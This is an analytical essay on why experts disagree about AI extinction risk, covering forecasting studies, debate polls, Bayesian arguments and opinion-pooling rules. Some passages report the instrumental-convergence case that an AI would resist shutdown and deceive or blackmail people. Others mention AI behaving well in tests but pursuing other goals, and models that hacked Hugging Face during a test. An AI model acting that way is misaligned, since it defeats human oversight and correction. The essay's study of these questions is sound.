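| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| Any of the same outcomes within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 0.4 |

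The "very bad outcomes" in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities over a thousand years, but they differed on timing. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% to the next century and 20% to the eight centuries after that.

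The table shows that the groups disagreed much less about whether AI could go very badly than about whether it would kill everyone soon. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one said that for them a 1% risk was high. But this doesn't mean the groups really agreed. A future in which most people are miserable is very different from one in which nobody is alive, and a danger in the year 2700 calls for different action from a danger in 2040. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the similarity of the answers is no reason to trust either group's forecast.

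### Speed and goals

The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. So in this study, unlike in some public arguments, the sceptics' low risk estimates did not come from a belief that powerful AI is impossible or centuries away.

The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a date, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve slowly and businesses to take years to adopt what laboratories invent. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed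 powerful AI but not put it into wide use, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group expected AI to speed up AI research, and thought that a system without a robot body could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

They disagreed at least as much about what a powerful AI would want. The concerned group relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to fill a bank account would both benefit from more computers, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. On this view, an AI could destroy humanity without hating it, because people were in the way or because it wanted the resources they live on.

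One sceptic, Blake, replied that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other sceptics added that deceit and violence have drawbacks even for a clever system, and that an AI trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. The concerned group answered that humans have unintentionally wiped out many animal species by taking over their habitats. An AI may also behave well in every test during training and still pursue something else in new situations.

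Blake's comparison is a good reply to the claim that a powerful AI would set out to kill everyone. It is weaker against the claim that people would die as a side effect, because cockroaches do well in human cities and most large animals don't. The two groups disagree on both claims. The concerned group's median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would cause extinction on purpose by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally, while the sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%.

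### Questions with answers by 2030

If the dispute were about facts that will soon be known, the two sides could settle it by waiting. The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they gave the probability of an event and their estimate of the risk if it happened.

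Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from its answer. Let *p* be the person's present probability of catastrophe and *c* the probability that the event happens. Let *q*₁ be their probability of catastrophe if it does happen and *q*₀ their probability if it doesn't. The score, called the *value of information*, is

V = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

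where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far the person's belief moves.

In one example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The value of this question to her, V, is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% as much.

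That was typical of the best questions. The concerned group's top question on events before 2030 was worth 2.4% of a crystal ball to the group's median member, and the sceptics' top question was worth 1.15% to the median sceptic. When each participant could choose their own best question, the medians rose to about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

These scores are low partly because a person's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to their present one. For Alice, 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. So someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1%.

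The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the median estimates at the start were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
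| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
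| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

The question about METR narrowed the gap between typical pairs from opposite sides the most. Yael, a concerned participant, put the risk at 22.9%, and Blake put it at 0.2%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

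Even that depends on whose forecast one uses. Yael gives the alarming result a 31.5% chance, so her average future estimate is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, the same as her estimate today. She has no reason to expect any convergence. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks METR is less likely to find such abilities than Yael does.

Percentage points also understate how much an alarming result would change sceptics' estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought such a result would mean dangerous AI was closer, but others took it as a sign that the tests were working and governments would react.

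Several topics that are often in the news had no bearing on the forecast of the median person on either side. They included whether American economic growth averages 4% a year, whether AI writes successful apps and academic reviews, and whether governments require testing. An AI solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics would hardly matter either, leaving the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%.

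People can also agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw a boom as proof that people can control powerful AI, and others saw it as proof that dangerous AI had arrived.

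These conditional forecasts are shaky. One question was about AI causing two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. The concerned group also said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. The 5% therefore means only "not much", and a better question might give a higher figure.

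### What 2026 can already tell

Most of the cruxes are about whether something will happen by 2030. These can be settled before the deadline only if the event happens. By autumn 2026, there had been events that were relevant to at least two of them.

One crux is whether superforecasters will become worried enough to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. In May and June 2026, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their estimate for extinction could hardly be higher, so the answer was still "no" in mid-2026, if the panel's superforecasters are similar to the tournament's. If it stays "no", the forecasts from 2023 imply that the median concerned participant should lower their estimate to about 17%, and the median sceptic to 0.02%.

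Another crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it has sought power. Hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power, and OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test comes close to meeting that part. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, and judges might not accept a pause or tighter controls. A "yes" would bring the median concerned participant's estimate to 30% and the median sceptic's to only 0.2%.

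The wording of the METR question could cause a similar argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked what "evade being deactivated" means. The phrase might cover an AI that rents space from several cloud companies so that one copy can replace another. It might also cover an AI that breaks into secure private computing centres, which is far harder. Sceptics and concerned participants may have pictured different events when they answered. If so, part of their disagreement was about what the question meant.

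Readers can use the same method on their own views. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could write down today what their estimate would be if METR reported such abilities, and what it would be if METR had found none by the end of 2030. If both answers are 1%, they should ask what evidence would change their mind.

### Starting points and trust in theory

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from beliefs more basic than those about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they wanted strong evidence before believing that humans would soon die out. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents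 after humans arrived, so they were more surprised by the claim that people would survive safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Humanity's long survival includes no period in which it shared the planet with smarter machines. The mammals didn't design humans, test them or decide when to release them. Neither is clearly the right comparison, so people who use different ones can have very different views of the risk before they look at any evidence about AI.

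The groups also differed in how much they trusted abstract arguments. The concerned participants were willing to follow an argument through many steps, while the sceptics were wary because they had seen too many clever predictions fail. Blake mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would break down at the start of 2000. The sceptics said they wanted evidence of dangerous abilities in real systems, which helps explain why the METR question mattered to them and a theoretical solution to alignment did not.

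Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. Of the possible events before 2030, the most informative to each group would be people like themselves changing their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median among sceptics wouldn't change. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that his reaction would depend on why they had changed their minds. That is reasonable, but it means a whole community could become much less afraid without affecting the other side's estimate.

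Still, the failure to converge is weaker evidence of different outlooks than it may seem. In eight weeks of discussion, the participants exchanged many arguments but learned few new facts about what AI will do. Even people who disagreed only about what will happen would have had little reason to change their minds. The 22 participants were also chosen because they disagreed, so a random group might have converged more.

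Differences of meaning can explain only a little of the gap between 20% and 0.12%, because everyone used the same definition. They explain more when newspapers compare one person's p(doom) with another's. Disagreements about facts that will be known by 2030 also explain little of the gap, at least on the questions anyone has thought of so far. Most of the gap seems to come from people's expectations for later decades, their starting points and how far they trust abstract argument. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't separate these influences, which would be hard to do because a person's forecast for 2080 rests almost entirely on their starting point and the arguments they trust.

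### An hour of argument at Harvard

An audience at Harvard University changed its views more readily, though not by much. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued there for 13 minutes that superhuman AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

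Of about 180 people present, 89 gave their probability of extinction or severe disempowerment both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60% range to the 60 to 80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean rose by about 0.26 in log odds, and the median concerned participant in the eight-week collaboration had moved down by about the same amount.

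| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again, so the pattern could mean that the audience was responding to what was said, but it could also mean that newcomers are easier to persuade. A talk by a good sceptic might have moved the same people down by 12 points. The audience also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that people were really updating their beliefs. But a one-sided case can raise confidence without making anyone more accurate.

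The event had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for higher numbers, although the poll was anonymous. The audience was also self-selected, and many were already alarmed. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the fall in the experts' numbers could easily be chance.

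The results are more useful as a warning about surveys that link knowledge of AI risk to fear of it. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. An hour later, their estimates were lower on average than the newcomers', because the newcomers had raised theirs. Someone who surveyed the audience only at the end might have concluded that studying AI risk makes people calmer.

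## Judging what the disagreement itself shows

Months of debate left worried experts and sceptics about as far apart as when they started. Some people treat this division as evidence in itself, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see it as a reason for alarm. In the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, argues that the predictions vary so widely because people are clueless, so we can't learn much about the world from them.

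### When disagreement counts as evidence

Disagreement is evidence of danger only if experts would be more likely to disagree when the danger is high than when it is low. Suppose a reader who hasn't yet heard what experts think gives a 10% chance that the danger is high. She assumes that experts would be divided with a probability of 80% if it is high and 50% if it is low. On learning that they are divided, she should move to

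(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.53 = 15%

If she thought experts were equally likely to be divided in both cases, her estimate would stay at 10%. If she swapped the 80% and the 50%, it would fall to 6.5%.

The inputs are invented, but it helps to fill in what else the experts might have concluded.

| What experts might have concluded | Chance if the danger is high | Chance if the danger is low | Her credence afterwards |
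|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are alarmed | 15% | 2% | 45% |
| They are divided | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Nearly all are unworried | 5% | 48% | 1% |

The division among experts raises her credence that advanced AI will turn out extremely badly, because she thought they might well have agreed that there was nothing to fear if the danger were low. Someone who expected experts to agree in warning of the danger if it were high should find the same division mildly reassuring.

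There are reasons to expect plenty of disagreement even if AI is safe. For example, people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry is the source of the story that AI could destroy humanity. If that's right, alarm among company staff would be common whether or not the danger was real.

Which experts hold each view can be more informative than the fact that they disagree. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said people at AI companies are generally more concerned the more senior they are. If senior staff see more of what the newest systems do, their greater concern is some evidence that the danger is high. But they may have chosen safety-minded employers because they were already worried, which would produce the same pattern even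 if there were no danger.

A reader should also count the experts' disagreement as evidence only once. Someone who settled on a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome after years of reading about the disagreement has already taken it into account, and shouldn't move to 15% after reading about it again.

### Division as a mark of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their argument in If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book. It has five steps:

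1. Experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works.
2. AI experts do. Three scientists won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that led to modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.
3. AI is therefore an immature field, whose members don't understand what they are building.
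4. Immature fields usually can't build anything very dangerous, but AI companies can, because they grow their systems through training instead of designing each part.
5. It is alarming when people make ever more powerful machines that they don't understand.

In the fourth step, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't find the field's immaturity reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because building one requires detailed knowledge of how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow bombs without that knowledge, and who kept arguing as the explosions got larger.

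The weakest step is inferring that the field is immature because its experts disagree. Hinton and LeCun disagree largely about what future machines will do, and experts in mature fields can disagree about the future too.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They think nearly all of the project's scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. But they would have been agreeing about what would happen if such a war broke out. The same scientists could have disagreed widely about the chance of war, which depended on governments. A comparable question about AI would be whether a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone would be dangerous, and far fewer experts would disagree about that.

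The argument also depends less on the disagreement than it seems to. AI companies can't fully explain how their systems work inside, which is better evidence that the field is immature than disagreement between scientists is. A reader who already knows this should change their view only a little when they learn that scientists disagree.

The field's immaturity is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that AI is safe, and equally anyone who is nearly certain that it will kill everyone, as Yudkowsky is. He and Soares accept that expert disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, but they say it should at least be worrying. That is fair for a reader who had assumed that the companies understood their own machines.

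### Numbers without a sound basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, draw a different lesson from the wide range of estimates. Their argument, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about what governments may do:

1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number comes from.
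2. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases (induction), a trusted model (deduction) or personal judgement backed by a good record (subjective estimation).
3. None of these works for human extinction from AI.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on such probabilities.

*Inductive estimates* need similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI risk have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The eight-week adversarial collaboration supports their view, because its two groups relied on different past cases and still disagreed widely at the end.

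*Deductive estimates* need a model that people have reason to trust. Astronomers have one for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can estimate the chance of a huge impact that nobody has ever seen. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this estimate far less reliable than those behind the asteroid model. The estimate also gives no information about whether people would lose control of such a system.

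That leaves *subjective estimates*, which vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. A good record on other subjects doesn't help much either. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

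Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability, and another, G, who gives the same forecasts as F but never goes below 1%. They assume that all true probabilities between 0 and 100% are equally common, so G is wrong on only one question in 100, and then by less than one percentage point. On the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises forecasters heavily for being confidently wrong, G's average score is worse by only about 1 in 10,000. Luck affects the scores far more than that, and they calculate that F and G would each need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts before F could be expected to have the better score.

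That figure assumes F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. For a forecaster who never went below 10%, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the difference between 1% and one in a million than to the difference between 1% and 10%. Even so, only 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers by mid-2025.

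Heidy Khlaaf complains that nobody can prove these claims wrong. If everyone is alive in 2036, Evan Hubinger can still say that "more than 10%" was a sensible estimate. But nobody can prove an estimate of one in a million wrong either, unless the catastrophe happens, so her complaint is a reason to trust very low estimates less, as well as high ones. It applies less to the steps of the argument, because tests can show whether an AI system can copy itself or hide a bad goal.

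In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the prominent AI researcher Sara Hooker says extinction "isn't a credible risk" and asks why the debate isn't based on evidence. She recalls that Sam Altman thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, though it now seems quaint. That false alarm is a reason to trust his later warnings somewhat less, but it is weak evidence about far more powerful systems. Hooker's claim is also an estimate that needs support.

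The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that uncertainty weakens claims on both sides, a point Aryeh Englander made in a comment that appears on AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. They also say that if any figures deserve weight, the superforecasters' lower ones do. Similarly, Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, even though she says the predictions show how clueless people are.

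By the likelihood test, the estimates are uninformative if they would look the same whether the danger was high or low. A reader who accepts that they are uninformative should keep whatever credence they had before, not drop to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason for a minister not to present 10% as a measured probability. But they limit it to public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

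### A risk that nobody can rule out

Some people avoid giving a number but still think the danger deserves attention. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, called estimates of the risk "just guessing" but said the risk is "not zero". Many insiders seem to agree that the danger is serious. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

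One could argue that the risk of AI causing extinction isn't negligible, because many informed people have considered it and can't rule it out. If the risk were negligible, they would be able to.

The questionable claim is that informed people can rule out negligible risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes a case in which they could. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that such reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

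Those scientists had a theory that let them do the calculation. Nobody has such a theory for superintelligent AI, so informed people would be unable to rule out extinction whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The fact that they can't rule it out is therefore very weak evidence about how large the risk is. "Not zero" is also a much weaker claim than "not negligible", since a chance of one in a billion isn't zero.

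The Homeland Security Newswire article also warns that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. That is true, but severity affects which probabilities people can safely ignore. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash is a very good reason to ground a plane, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic.

A better version of the argument starts from the fact that many informed people give the risk a substantial probability. Suppose a group of experts puts the risk at 10%, and an unworried reader thinks there is even a 1% chance that she should adopt their estimate. That alone adds 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1 percentage points, to her own estimate. To stay below 0.1%, she must be more than 99% sure that the experts are wrong. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of extinction must be about 99% sure that the experts who give low figures are wrong. Few people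 have good enough evidence about the experts to be that sure either way. This argument counts against estimates near 0% and 100%, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2% and 17%.

### Whether honest people can keep disagreeing

A theorem in mathematics seems to imply that disagreement like this shouldn't last at all. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give the same probability to a claim if three conditions hold:

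- They have a *common prior*, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They are honest Bayesian reasoners. They say what they believe, and they update on evidence exactly as probability theory requires.
- Their opinions are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Two people can come to agree without sharing their evidence. Aumann illustrates this with a coin that might be biased, where both people start by thinking every degree of bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each works out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

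Agreement is harder to reach if neither person knows how many tosses the other had. A figure of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, so each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses at first. Aumann's theorem implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging updated figures. Published estimates of AI risk have the same problem, because a bare "10%" doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

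Common knowledge requires more than knowing what the other person thinks. In a card version of Aumann's abstract example, someone draws card 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Greta learns only that it is 1 or 2, and Henry learns only that it isn't 4. Both know what kind of information the other gets. When asked how likely it is that the card is 1 or 4, Greta says 1/2 and Henry says 1/3. They disagree even though each could have worked out the other's answer in advance.

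But once Henry has said 1/3, Greta knows that he has ruled out the 4, and he knows that she knows this. If the card were 3, she would have been told that it was 3 or 4, so she would now be sure it was 3 and would say 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Henry infers that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 too. Greta's answer hasn't changed, but hearing her repeat it has given him new information.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work showing that similar results hold under much weaker conditions. For example, if people are slightly unsure whether the other person is honest, they can disagree only slightly. People can also have many biases, provided that part of them recognises these and tries to correct for them. But the results still require a common prior, because people who start from different priors can disagree forever.

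Cowen and Hanson think most people's priors differ in a suspicious way, because each person assumes they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people criticise this habit when they see it in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore call most lasting disagreements "dishonest", meaning that people break standards of reasoning they expect others to follow, not that they are lying. They tentatively conclude that most people aren't purely seeking the truth, even if they sincerely believe they are.

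They also describe a sign that people aren't using each other's opinions properly. Suppose John thinks a car is six years old and Mary thinks it is three. If both were using each other's opinions properly, Mary couldn't predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below her own. In real arguments, she can usually predict that he will stay above three. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could have made the same kind of prediction, since the sceptics' estimates as a group stayed far below the concerned group's for eight weeks.

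All three of Aumann's conditions fail to some extent in the debate about AI. The common prior fails most clearly, because people start from different comparisons and differ in how far they trust abstract arguments. Their reasoning also isn't fully Bayesian. In the collaboration, for example, the concerned group's median answer to one question fell by more than half when people had an hour to think instead of ten minutes. The public rarely has common knowledge of experts' opinions, since experts use different definitions and don't say how far their figures already account for other people's views. The collaboration largely fixed the last problem by giving everyone the same definition and having them summarise each other's views. Its participants still disagreed, which suggests that different priors and imperfect reasoning matter more.

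The participants weren't necessarily dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense. They allow for honest disagreement about values, and about facts when people's inborn attitudes differ in ways that don't flatter them. A general distrust of long abstract arguments might be one such attitude. But each group in the collaboration gave more weight to its own kind of expert, which looks more like the bias Cowen and Hanson describe.

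Their argument applies to both camps, so it can't show which is at fault. If people disagree because they overrate their own reasoning, they would disagree whether AI was dangerous or safe. In that case, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the fact that the dispute has lasted.

### Acting on a disputed number

People who can't agree on a probability may still be able to agree on what to do. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a certain measure, *r* the fraction of that risk the measure would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than C, or equivalently if

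p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose Ivan puts the risk at 2%, Julia puts it at 17%, and both value the loss at $1,000 trillion. A safety testing programme would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth funding if the risk is above 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%, so both should support it without having to settle their disagreement first.

Suppose the only measure available is a long pause in AI development, which would also remove a tenth of the risk but would cost $10 trillion. The threshold rises to 10%, which lies between Ivan's estimate of 2% and Julia's of 17%. The pause is worth $17 trillion by Julia's estimate and $2 trillion by Ivan's, so she should support it and he should oppose it.

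The result also depends heavily on the value of *L*. If Ivan valued the loss ten times higher, the threshold for the pause would fall to 1% and he would support it too. If he treated extinction as an infinite loss, he would have to accept any sacrifice that reduced the risk even slightly. The Normal Tech essay compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such reasoning and recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

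The value of *r* matters just as much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make AI more dangerous, *r* is negative for the pause, and Julia should oppose it even at 17%. She and Ivan might do better to study what a pause would do than to keep arguing about *p*.

Finally, Ivan's 2% may be low only because he expects governments to act. Perhaps he thinks the risk is 1% if they regulate AI and 11% if they don't, and that they are 90% likely to regulate it. His overall estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. This doesn't mean regulation is unnecessary, since he thinks it would cut the risk by ten percentage points. To decide whether to regulate, he should use 11%, the risk without regulation, as *p*.

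Another reader of the Normal Tech essay explained the mistake with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a mission could divert it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. The same reader doubted that anyone could make such estimates for AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what "no safety measures" would mean. But Ivan only has to compare the risk with and without the particular law that a government is considering, assuming that companies otherwise behave as he expects.

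## Combining many estimates into one

A minister who is considering Julia's pause needs to know whether the risk is above 10%. Ivan's 2% and Julia's 17% don't settle that, so she needs a rule for turning several people's probabilities into one. Statisticians call this *pooling*, and four rules are common:

- The *mean* is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.
- The *median* is the middle probability.
- To get the *geometric mean of odds*, convert each probability to odds, multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert back: pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Averaging the log odds gives the same result.
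- *Extremising* pushes a pooled figure away from 50%. The usual way is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which multiplies the log odds by *a*.

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The table shows each rule's result and how it changes if the lowest or highest estimate becomes more extreme. The last row uses a power of 1.73, which Jaime Sevilla recommends for large groups in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*.

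| Rule | The five estimates | 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 90% becomes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.4% | 3.1% | 17.1% |
| The same, extremised | 1.3% | 0.26% | 6.1% |

The expert at 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 25 percentage points. Changing the least worried expert's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 barely changes the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half. Extremising lowers the pooled estimate because it moves figures below 50% towards zero.

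A survey's headline figure therefore depends on both the answers and the rule used to combine them. AI Impacts could truthfully report 10% (the median) or 18.3% (the mean) from its latest round, and the Summit's organisers could report 25% or 34%. A geometric mean of odds would give another figure for each, but AI Impacts would first have to decide how to handle answers of 0%.

An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the geometric mean of odds zero. A single answer of 100% pushes it to 100%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid the problem by applying such rules only where nobody gives a zero. But some survey respondents do type 0%, and surveyors can't tell what they mean by it. If the calmest of the five experts typed 0%, the geometric mean of odds should be 10% if they meant 1 in 200, but 2% if they meant one in a million.

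### What the rules can't all do

Dietrich and List compare pooling rules by the requirements they meet, three of which matter most here. If everyone gives the same probabilities, the group should give them too. The group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities people give that event. The result should be the same whether people learn something before or after pooling their opinions.

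The mean fails the last of these. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, and then a test result arrives that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If both update first, they move to 9.2% and 90.9%, and the mean is 50%. Taking the mean first gives 25.5%, which the test result raises to 77%. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer is 50.1% in either order. The median also passes for an odd number of people, because a shared update doesn't change who is in the middle.

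The other two rules can give probabilities that are inconsistent across questions. In an example adapted from the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts consider three possible futures: AI kills everyone, AI takes power but people live on, or neither happens. Each expert gives 50% to a different future and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each future a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of only 75%.

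One reader of the post suggested scaling the results up so that they sum to 100%. The author replied that the probability of extinction would then be 32.5% if a pollster asked only about extinction and 33.3% if she also asked about the other futures, even though nobody had changed their mind.

This conflict has no complete solution. Dietrich and List cite a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, for questions with at least three possible outcomes, weighted averages of probabilities are the only rules that respect unanimous opinions and treat each event separately. But as the jump from 50% to 77% shows, the result of such an average depends on when the evidence arrives, unless one expert gets all the weight.

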